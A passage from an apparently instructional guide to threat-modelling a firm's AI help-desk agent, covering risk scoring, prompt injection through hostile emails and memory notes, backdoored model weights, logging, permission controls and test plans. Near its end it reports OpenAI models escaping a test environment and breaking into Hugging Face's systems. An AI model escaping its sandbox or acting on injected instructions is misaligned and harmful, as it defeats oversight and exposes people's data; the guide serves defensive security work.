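The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they won't be if one filter catches them all. Even so, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection when attempts are almost free.

The same weights, equally susceptible to injected instructions, can lead to different levels of harm depending on what the firm connects to the model. If Larkfield used its model in a chatbot with no private data or tools, an injected instruction might cause no loss that CVSS measures, and the base score would be 0. If the model ran an agent that could open one customer's records, the loss of confidentiality might be rated Low, for a score of 5.3. If the agent could open every contract, the score would be 7.5.

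The score for a backdoored model also depends on which step of the attack the team assesses. The attacker needs a developer to download and load the file, so an assessment of the download would count user interaction as required and could give a score of 6.5. By the time the attacker emails the secret phrase, the developer has already loaded the file, so an assessment of the email would count no further user interaction and could give 7.5.

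CVSS can adjust a score for whether an official fix exists, and EchoLeak had one. Nobody can issue a similar fix for prompt injection in general. Larkfield could replace a backdoored model, but only after detecting the backdoor and finding a clean copy it could trust.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has proposed a scoring system, AIVSS, that takes more account of how a firm uses its agent. It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). A scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and then rates ten factors that may amplify the risk. These include how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, according to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unofficial summary. The final score also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for existing mitigations, and again ranges from 0 to 10.

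This is a sensible response to the problem of the three deployments because it makes the scorer consider what the agent can do, but it also gives people more judgements to disagree about. OWASP includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales, which is a real concern for any score of this kind. A rating of 2 may mean more autonomy than a rating of 1 without meaning twice as much, so doing arithmetic on the ratings can make them look more precise than they are.

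OWASP also lists ten core risks for agents, which experts ranked from most to least severe. The list doesn't settle Larkfield's ranking, because the hostile email could fall under tool misuse (first), memory and context manipulation (sixth), or goal and instruction manipulation (tenth). OWASP acknowledges that the risks overlap and reinforce each other. The nearest heading for the tampered base model is supply chain and dependency risk, which is eighth.

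Larkfield could get some idea of how reliable the method is by having two people score both attacks independently. If their scores differ by more than the gap between the attacks, the team shouldn't base a decision on that gap.

### Scoring a whole path

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) scores complete attack paths instead of single flaws. Its framework uses attack trees with defences attached, and the paper demonstrates it on a hospital assistant that answers questions, reads patient records and calls outside tools. The attacker aims to interfere with medical procedures, leak records or cut off access to them.

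The method works as follows:

1. For each step, find a published CVE that resembles it and borrow that CVE's answers on attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction.
2. Calculate the step's exploitability with the CVSS formula.
3. Where the attacker has alternatives, take the highest figure, because they will choose the easiest route.
4. Where the attacker needs several steps, take the lowest figure, because the hardest step holds them back.
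5. Add the impact once, at the goal, to get a base score.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also adjust the complexity of the final step to match the majority of the steps that prepare for it. In a tie, they choose High and call this conservative, although High complexity lowers the score.

In their results, the row for model tampering lists 3.89, "Low" and "7.5 (High)". The 3.89 is the path's exploitability, which is the maximum possible, and "Low" is the attack complexity, meaning the attack is easy. The 7.5 is the severity of the whole path, after adding 3.60 for a High loss of integrity. The row might seem to contradict itself because CVSS also uses "Low" for the severity of full scores of 3.9 or less.

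Model tampering thus scores the same as prompt injection. This is hard to accept for a firm like Larkfield, where anyone can email the help desk but few people can write to the weight files. An exploitability of 3.89 is possible only if the attacker can get in over the network with no account and no help from a user. By the same formula, the path would score 6.5 if changing the weights required an ordinary account on the build server, and 4.9 if it required an administrator's account. The published rating therefore reflects the CVEs that Nagaraja and Bahsi chose to borrow and their stated decision to rate a hospital with no defences in place.

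The scores also barely distinguish between threats, since 13 of the 15 paths score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite Bahar and Wazan's earlier finding that CVSS scores vary too little across individual attacks on language models, and had hoped that scoring whole paths would help. They attribute the remaining clustering to assuming easy network access and giving each goal a single High impact. They consider the scores most useful for comparing a path before and after adding defences.

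For prompt injection, securing every route by which an attacker might take over the prompt channel lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.3, while adding only guardrails around the model lowered it to 5.9. The routes in the hospital's tree include stolen accounts, infected computers and intercepted connections. A stranger can email Larkfield's help desk without using any of these, so the scores don't establish that stronger logins would do more for Larkfield than guardrails.

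Scoring a path by its lowest figure also fails to account for the number of steps. An attacker with an even chance at each of two independent steps has a one in four chance of completing both, and another such step reduces that to one in eight, but the score stays the same. This would tend to overstate the threat from the tampered base model, which depends on a longer series of steps succeeding. Exploitability measures how easy an attack is, so the team still needs a separate estimate of probability.

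### What attackers tried on exposed model servers

Evidence of what attackers do helps in estimating the probability of a threat. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) collected some direct evidence with a honeypot, a decoy server that exists only to record what strangers do to it. The decoy imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machines. By default, Ollama lets anyone who can reach it use it without a password. Simple scripts, rather than a real model, returned plausible answers, including correct ones to basic arithmetic.

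The researchers ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. A commercial cloud provider and a university network each hosted one simpler and one more responsive version. Together, the four copies recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What the visitors did | Count |
|---|---|
| Asked which models or software version the server had | 79% of all interactions |
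| Sent input to a model | 56,063 requests |
| Tried to download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 requests |
| Asked for model downloads using file paths, such as those of stored passwords and keys | 55 requests |
| Sent plainly harmful prompts, such as a request for a drug recipe | 19 requests |

Most prompts were trivial sums or requests to repeat a word, probably to check that a model was there. In more serious attempts, visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, extract system prompts and earlier conversations, and make the supposed model read and write files through tools. Some tried to create models under the names of official ones.

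One visitor tried to create a model whose template contained an instruction to send user data to an outside address. This would fall under the ATLAS technique Modify Prompt Construction Logic. The address used a domain reserved for examples, so the visitor was probably running an automated test rather than trying to steal data.

These counts are a better measure of requests than of attackers. A single address accounted for up to 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total. One person can use many addresses, and some visitors were probably legitimate research scanners, as Elzer and colleagues acknowledge.

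For Larkfield, the study is good evidence that strangers will find a model server left open to the internet and will try ordinary break-ins as well as prompts. It provides very little evidence about either of the attacks the team wants to rank. The decoy had no mailbox or shared drive, so it was poorly suited to detecting indirect prompt injection, and the study observed none. The decoy also had no weights or training process, and the study excluded training attacks by design.

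### Attacks that are easier to see

Prompt attacks are generally easier to observe than weight tampering, and the honeypot is an extreme case. Prompt attacks leave text behind, and anyone with access to a product can try one and share a screenshot the same day, while a backdoor may never be discovered. A team that ranks threats by the number of known cases will tend to put prompt injection above weight tampering, even if the two are equally common.

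A simple calculation with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that victims notice 90% of prompt attacks but only 5% of weight attacks. If the public record contained nine prompt attacks and one weight attack, the best estimate of the true numbers would be:

prompt attacks: 9 ÷ 0.90 = 10

weight attacks: 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

The attack recorded less often would actually be twice as common. But nobody knows the detection rates, and a team could use this reasoning to justify almost any fear. Poor visibility is a reason to widen the range of estimates, but it isn't evidence that hidden attacks are happening.

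Research papers may push the count in the opposite direction, since researchers can publish an attack because it is new, whether or not criminals would use it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 threats to machine-learning systems: 55 from academic literature, 26 from ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Such a list is a good source of threats to consider, but the number of entries for each kind of attack doesn't measure how often it happens.

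The poisoning experiments have the same limitation, since they don't show that anybody is planting backdoors. To estimate the likelihood at Larkfield, the team has to consider who could reach the weights, what they would gain, and whether they have an easier way to get it.

### Which attack comes first at Larkfield

The team can now compare the hostile email with the tampered base model. It assumes that the agent can open only the records of the customer whose email it is handling, but can still send mail to any address. For each attack, the team multiplies the expected number of successes in a year by the loss from each success. **Every figure below is invented for illustration**, and both sets are meant to be defensible.

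| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile email** | | |
| Attempts a year | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 2% |
| Loss from each success | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| *Expected loss a year* | *$20,000* | *$2,000* |
| **Tampered base model** | | |
| Chance of loading one in a year | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance that the attacker then uses it on Larkfield | 10% | 25% |
| Loss if that happens | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
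| *Expected loss a year* | *$500* | *$5,000* |

The tampered model would cause a much larger loss because the backdoor would keep working. The attacker could forge one customer's address after another until somebody found the cause, and Larkfield would then have to rebuild the agent.

The email is 40 times as costly as the tampered model under the first set of values, but the tampered model is two and a half times as costly as the email under the second. The losses per incident are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes entirely from the probabilities, which the team knows least about.

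The most useful result is probably the break-even point. If the email costs $20,000 a year, the tampered model costs as much only when the chance of both loading one and having it used against Larkfield reaches 2% a year. In the first set that chance is 0.05%. The team can judge whether 2% is believable for a firm that downloads one model from a maker it has checked without knowing the exact chance. A firm whose developers try out a new model from the hub every week might reach a different answer.

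Some of the inputs are easier to improve than others. Larkfield can estimate the success rate of hostile emails by sending some to a test copy of the agent, and it can count how many models its developers download and from whom. It has no comparable way to measure how often attackers put backdoors in public models, so its estimate of that frequency should remain a wide range.

Expected loss isn't the only reasonable basis for ranking. Larkfield might absorb $20,000 every year but go out of business after losing $1,000,000 once. Its owners could then rank the tampered model highest even with the first set of values.

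The mail tool is a good place to start whichever threat ranks first, because both attacks have to go through it. The ranking matters more when the team decides whether to spend its remaining time testing the agent with hostile emails or checking where its base model came from.

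## Turning the threat model into controls, detections and tests

Larkfield will restrict the agent's mail tool first, because both main attacks go through it. The team still has to decide how to handle the other attack steps, how to detect them, and how to test its defences.

ATT&CK links each technique to mitigations, which prevent it or limit the damage, and to a detection strategy, which describes how to notice it. The strategy includes analytics, which give the pattern to look for on a particular platform and the data components that would contain it. For Valid Accounts, the mitigations include a second login factor and the data components include logon session creation. An analyst who starts with "a thief used the contractor's password" can therefore quickly find a control to add and a log to switch on.

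ATLAS has mitigations too. One of them, AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), covers an agent's actions, tool use and data access as well as the model's input and output, according to Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents*. But ARMO, a security vendor, points out that ATLAS classifies what attackers do, not what defenders can detect, and that some techniques leave no evidence while a system is running. Larkfield has to make some of the links itself:

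| | Stolen login | Overwritten weights | Planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Second login factor | Few people can write to the file; the server checks it before loading | Limits on records and recipients |
| Record | Logon session creation | File modification | The full prompt, with the source of each part |
| Pattern to look for | A login from an unfamiliar place | A change outside the quarterly training run | A tool request that doesn't match the ticket |
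| What the record leaves open | Whether the contractor is travelling | What the new weights do | Whether the sentence caused the request |

### What a signature on a model proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one digit in a 140-gigabyte weight file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. To create a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it.

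A valid signature doesn't show that the file was sound when it was signed, or that the signer is honest. Both problems occur in ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes a campaign called TamperedChef, whose operators distributed malicious PDF editors with valid code-signing certificates. They obtained the certificates through shell companies registered in the US, and when an issuer revoked one, they got another through a different company.

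Attackers can also release a malicious file through an honest publisher's own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports on a criminal group that steals access tokens from the memory of automated build systems and uses them to publish compromised packages that pass automated trust checks. Neither case involved altered weights, but a signature on a weight file has the same limits.

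| How the weights were altered | Would a hash or signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| A contractor overwrites the finished file | Yes, if the server checks the file each time it loads it and the contractor can't change the stored hash |
| A developer downloads a copy from a lookalike account | Only if Larkfield already knows the real maker's key or hash, because the impostor can sign too |
| An attacker changes the template packed in with the weights | Yes, if the hash covers the whole file |
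| A customer plants misleading tickets | No, because Larkfield's own build server signs the result |
| Somebody poisons the base model's training data | No, because the maker signs it in good faith |
| An attacker flips bits in the server's memory | No, because the file is unchanged |

Signing is still worth doing because it takes little effort and protects well against the contractor. For the planted tickets, Larkfield needs a signed record of which tickets were used to train which weights. The record would let the team remove a suspicious customer's tickets and retrain without guessing which versions of the model they had affected, though it wouldn't prove that any ticket was honest.

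### What scanning and testing can find

"Model scanning" can mean looking for malware in a file or looking for a backdoor in the weights. Malware scanners search for commands that would run when someone opens the file. They are useful because attackers disguise malware as models on Hugging Face, as Help Net Security reports. But they miss a backdoor made only of altered weights, because it contains no such commands. A team that records "scanned, clean" should say which kind of scan it ran.

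Testers can easily measure a backdoor if they know its trigger, as Souly and colleagues did. If they don't, general tests can completely miss a change to the model, as Mithril Security's benchmark of PoisonGPT showed.

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. Suppose the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000:

50,000³ = 125 trillion possible triggers

Testing them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 4,000 years, so backdoor scanners need shortcuts, such as searching for short inputs that change the output unusually sharply or for odd patterns in the model's internal calculations. These shortcuts depend on assumptions about the backdoor, so a scanner built to find a fixed phrase may not find a condition such as the year in *Sleeper Agents*.

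A published detection rate therefore means little without its conditions. A buyer should ask how large the tested models were, who planted the backdoors, what the triggers looked like, whether the scanner had a clean copy for comparison, and how often it raised a false alarm. The last figure matters because tampered models are probably rare. Take the 0.5% chance of loading one from the first set of invented figures in Larkfield's ranking, and suppose that a scanner catches 80% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models:

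chance that a flagged model is tampered = (0.005 × 0.80) ÷ (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.02) = 17%

chance that a model which passes is tampered = (0.005 × 0.20) ÷ (0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.98) = 0.1%

An alarm would be wrong five times out of six, so it should lead to an investigation rather than an accusation. A pass would usefully reduce the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, but only for the kinds of backdoor covered by the 80% figure.

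A narrower behavioural test is probably the most useful one for Larkfield. Before each new version goes live, the team can run both it and the previous version on the same few hundred emails and compare their tool requests. This would catch a clumsy change by a contractor or a bad batch of tickets, but not a backdoor that both versions inherited from the base model.

### Which logs a prompt attack needs

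Ordinary security tools record little of what passes between an agent and its model. Network monitoring records an encrypted connection to the model's server, and Kovrr observes that this connection looks the same whatever the agent does next. Kovrr sells AI risk products, but the point is sound. *13 million tool calls* describes how even Elastic, which sells security monitoring, gave hundreds of developers coding agents and then realised that it had no record of what the agents did. Elastic wrote a 280-line script to log every tool call, which has since recorded over 13 million calls from more than 1,100 machines.

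Tool calls alone wouldn't explain an indirect injection, though. Datadog, another monitoring company, found that its investigators had to connect prompts with retrieved content, model responses and tool calls to follow a request through to an action. Larkfield should record the following for every run of its agent, all under one shared identifier:

1. The email or chat request that started the run, and the ticket it belongs to.
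2. Each document and memory note that the application fetched, with its source.
3. The full prompt as the model received it, and the model's reply.
4. Every tool request, with its arguments, and whether the surrounding code allowed it.
5. The version of the model and of the system prompt. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the model version because it makes faults easier to trace.

Standard log exports may omit the text of documents that an agent reads, which is where an indirect injection would be. Elastic Security Labs lists five event types that two Anthropic products, Claude Code and Cowork, send to a firm's monitoring system. They cover the user's prompt, which tool ran and whether it succeeded, whether a person or a setting approved it, and requests and errors at the model's API. None of the five, as listed, is for document text.

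The source of a log also matters. Holmwood (2026) compared three places from which to observe an agent and concluded that only one shows what occurred, while the others describe what should occur. For Larkfield, the mail server's record of the recipient is stronger evidence that a quotation went to Harrow Dental than a model's reply that it sent one.

Full prompt logs contain customers' contracts and correspondence, which makes them a target for theft. Deleting them quickly reduces that risk but may destroy the evidence of a slow attack, such as a false note or a planted ticket. Larkfield might keep full prompts for a month, and the sources of notes and training tickets for as long as the notes and weights are in use.

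### Normal and malicious activity that look alike

Even good logs may not show whether anything is wrong. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes two intrusions from Elastic's threat report for April to September 2026, in which attackers who already had access to a computer ran commands through trusted AI applications. On a Windows machine, the attacker used Claude Code to prepare tools and open a concealed connection to an outside server. On a Mac, the attacker ran commands through the ChatGPT desktop application to read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then open the user's saved passwords.

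Help Net Security points out that neither case shows a flaw in the application. Neither involved prompt injection, as far as the account goes, but both matter for prompt attacks because a hijacked agent would leave similar records. Elastic's Mike Nichols says that when an attacker is behind an agent, its activity "looks exactly like the employee who installed it".

Elastic has also published a case from 23 July 2026 that it could not resolve from its records. On a developer's Mac, Claude Code was running with a setting that skips requests for human approval. Command shells under it then did the following:

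1. They tried the login page of a web address repeatedly until it responded, sent a username and password, and downloaded a summary of spending figures.
2. They opened a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on the laptop reachable from the internet without changing the firewall.
3. They installed background jobs that kept the tunnel running after a restart and checked every minute that it was still up.
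4. They looked for related programs running on the machine.

An intruder might do all of this to keep a hidden way into the laptop, but so might a developer who wanted to check a home-made advertising dashboard while away from the desk. The status messages were partly in Russian, and one of the tunnel programs had a bad reputation with antivirus services, but both facts fit either explanation. Several of Elastic's detection rules fired on different parts of the sequence, but none covered all of it.

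Mapping the activity to ATT&CK didn't help to decide between the two. Elastic matched it to techniques such as Protocol Tunneling and Launch Agent, and they fit well. But ATT&CK techniques describe actions, and the doubt was about who wanted the activity done and why.

According to DQ Channels, alerting on every unusual action by an AI application would swamp analysts, while trusting approved applications by default would hide attacks. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* instead recommends alerting on outcomes such as access to credentials, connections to unusual destinations and new background jobs, whichever program caused them. It bases this on the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

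Larkfield can do the same with four alerts: mail to an address that isn't on the customer's record, a contract opened for a ticket that isn't about a contract, a new memory note that mentions an email address, and a weight file that changes outside the training run. Each alert needs the ticket attached, because without it the analyst would have the same problem as in the July case.

In their investigation, Hugging Face staff used language models to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Commercial services blocked the attack material under their safety rules, so the staff had to run their own models. A firm whose incident plan relies on a model to read hostile prompts should check beforehand that the model will process them.

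### Why permissions matter more than filters

A prompt filter checks text before it reaches the model, or checks the model's reply, and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Many filters are language models or smaller classifiers trained on known attacks. They stop careless and copied attempts and produce useful alerts.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. They can rephrase the instruction, translate it, split it between two documents or present it as a routine office procedure, and keep trying until something gets through. A wording that works once may keep working, so a filter that blocks 99% of a fixed set of attacks could still let one attacker through every time. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's safeguards around Copilot.

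The filter also has to judge meaning, which is the same thing the model gets wrong. "Please send the contract to our new accountant" may be an attack or an honest request, and Larkfield can't tell which from the wording. Checking whether the accountant's address is on Harrow's record doesn't require interpreting the sentence, so the result is the same however the attacker phrases the request.

Endor Labs' *Introducing Agent Governance* argues that the model can't be the security control and that a predictable layer outside it should decide on each important action. Endor Labs sells such a layer and gives no measurements in that piece, but the argument follows from how models work and doesn't depend on its product. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes another such layer, for coding agents. Prempti intercepts each tool call, checks it against written rules and informs the agent whether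 the call is allowed, denied or needs a person's approval. It also has a monitoring mode that only records what the rules would have done, which the developers recommend using first.

Larkfield could start in the same way, because a recipient rule that blocks genuine customers when it is introduced will soon be removed. It should use "ask" sparingly, since people who have to approve every action tend to stop reading the requests or turn them off, as the developer's settings in Elastic's July case suggest.

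Permission limits have gaps too. They rely on accurate data, so an attacker can defeat the recipient check by persuading staff to add a false address to Harrow's record. They also don't stop harmful content from going to the right person. But a team can list these gaps and test each one, which is impossible for all the wordings that a filter will miss.

### SAFE-AI: from a threat to an assessment

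Larkfield's team can choose its controls freely, but US federal agencies and many of their suppliers have to select theirs from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the standards agency NIST. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), connects that catalogue to ATLAS. It identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and divides a system into four elements: environment, AI platform, AI models and AI data. For each threat, a table lists the relevant controls for each element, a related ATLAS entry and the residual risk once the controls are in place.

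Larkfield's tampered base model would go through the framework like this:

1. **Threat.** The matching row is "Backdoor and malware insertion".
2. **Technique.** The row refers to AML.T0018, then called Backdoor ML Model. Poison AI Model is now one of its sub-techniques.
3. **Controls.** For the AI model element, the row lists protection of stored information (SC-28), protection against malicious code (SI-03), system monitoring (SI-04) and integrity checks (SI-07).
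4. **Assessment.** SAFE-AI supplies interview questions for assessors, arranged by control and system element. For SI-07, an assessor at Larkfield might reasonably ask which reference copy the server compares the weights with, who can change that reference, and what happens if they differ. The assessor could then alter one byte in a test copy and see whether the server refuses to load it.

Larkfield could pass this assessment with the backdoor in place. If the developer downloaded a doctored file and the team recorded its hash, the integrity check would confirm only that the doctored file had not changed. The row's general advice includes testing for changes in performance, but a well-made backdoor causes none until the trigger appears. Penetration testing (CA-08) is among the controls for the environment and platform but not for the model.

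A separate row on supply chains, which refers to AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model, covers the download better. Its controls include provenance (SR-04), a documented history of where a component came from. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge in that row that somebody may have compromised a trusted source without its knowledge, in which case careful sourcing won't help. An assessor should therefore read related rows together and not treat one row's controls as complete.

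SAFE-AI is weaker on prompt injection. It mentions prompt attacks most clearly under "Insecure deserialization", an old type of software flaw in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. The related ATLAS entry is Command and Scripting Interpreter, and the main control is input validation (SI-10). That points an assessor towards cleaning the input, which works for SQL injection. The row on sensitive information disclosure is more useful to Larkfield. It mentions prompts crafted to extract data from connected sources, and its controls include least privilege (AC-06) and limits on information flow (AC-04).

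Kressel and colleagues also say that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information. Larkfield should therefore protect its fine-tuned weights as strictly as the tickets it trained them on.

SAFE-AI gives federal assessors a familiar procedure and is clear about residual risk. It dates from April 2025, before MITRE added most of the agent techniques to ATLAS, so a team using it now has to add rows for memory and tools. When a firm rents its model, SAFE-AI treats many controls as shared between the firm and the provider, and the paperwork has to state who does which part.

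### Countermeasures in D3FEND, and emulated attacks

MITRE's D3FEND catalogue links attack techniques to the digital objects they involve, and those objects to countermeasures that protect or inspect them. This works tolerably well for a weight file, since file hashing protects any file. Ideally, D3FEND would also connect prompt attacks to countermeasures, but MITRE's pages for triggered and indirect prompt injection list no objects. Larkfield can fill this gap by naming the assembled prompt, the memory note and the tool request as its own objects.

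Defences are also growing more slowly than attacks in ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies, and over 10 mitigations. One mitigation can cover many techniques, so the counts aren't quite comparable, but a team shouldn't expect a separate mitigation for each technique.

The project's chatbot playbooks for prompt injection are more directly useful, because testers can repeat the same attack whenever they change the model. However, Cunningham and Dotter report no results, and testers would need to extend the chatbot scenarios to cover an agent with a mailbox and a memory.

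*Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) concludes that automated tests at the build stage can evaluate how well one ATLAS mitigation works against prompt injection. The mitigation is a set of guidelines that steer a model's behaviour, such as instructions in the system prompt. Running the tests at every build makes sense because a new model or a reworded system prompt can undo a defence that previously worked.

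A single attempt proves very little, because models choose their words partly at random. If a hostile email succeeds one time in twenty, a tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed, and 299 if it succeeds one time in a hundred. These figures apply only to the wording tested, so Larkfield should also have someone who knows the defences try to get round them.

Permission limits allow a much firmer test. The team can replace the model with a short program that requests the most harmful actions the team can think of, such as sending Harrow's contract to a stranger. If the surrounding code blocks every such request, it will block the same requests from the real model, whatever made the model send them. The drive used for testing should contain a fake contract with a unique phrase, so that the team can search outgoing mail, web requests and memory notes for the phrase afterwards.

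### The finished plan for Larkfield

| Threat | Control | Detection | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged email makes the agent send out a contract | Check the sender's domain; open only that customer's records; send only to addresses on file | A contract search on an unrelated ticket; a refused recipient | The program that always requests the worst action | An attacker who controls a customer's real mailbox |
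| Hidden text plants a false note in memory | Label each note with its source; let no note change a recipient | A new note that contains an address or an instruction | Plant a note, then send a genuine email a week later | A note with plausible but wrong advice |
| A developer downloads a tampered base model | Approved makers only; check the whole file against the maker's signature | A download from an unlisted account | Offer developers a harmless lookalike model | The maker's own copy has a backdoor |
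| A customer plants tickets before training | Staff review of the tickets selected; a cap on tickets from one customer | Different tool requests from the new and old versions | Add harmless marked tickets and see whether the review finds them | A few well-written tickets that look ordinary |
| A contractor overwrites the weights | Two people approve each release; the server checks the signature on loading | A file change outside the training run | Alter one byte in a test copy | The two people collude, or someone steals the signing key |
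| An altered model gives customers harmful advice | Fixed, approved text for any safety instruction | Complaints, and samples that staff read each week | Ask questions whose correct answers are in the manuals | Bad advice that appears only with a secret phrase |

Larkfield's owners need to read the last column, because they have to accept the risks it lists or pay to reduce them. Some of these risks will remain for as long as the firm uses a model it didn't train. For example, the owners might decide that the agent may draft replies about electrical faults but that a person must send them.

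### Signs that a threat model has failed

A reviewer doesn't need to repeat the whole analysis. Any of these is a reason to send a threat model back:

- The team has mapped a technique, but nobody can produce a log entry in which it would appear. Asking for one real example is the quickest check.
- The logs exist but share no identifier, so nobody can connect an outgoing email to the text that led to it.
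- "Guardrails" or "monitoring" is the control in nearly every row.
- The only thing preventing a harmful action is an instruction in the system prompt.
- The document treats a signature as protection against poisoned training data, or a malware scan as a search for backdoors.
- All the test prompts come from a public list, and the testers knew nothing about the filter they were testing.
- Each attack was tried once.
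- Analysts close alerts because the program involved is on the approved list.
- The firm deletes its records before a slow attack could show any effect.
- Nobody can say which data trained the model now in use.
- The model, its tools or the system prompt has changed since the last test.
- The column for remaining risk is empty.
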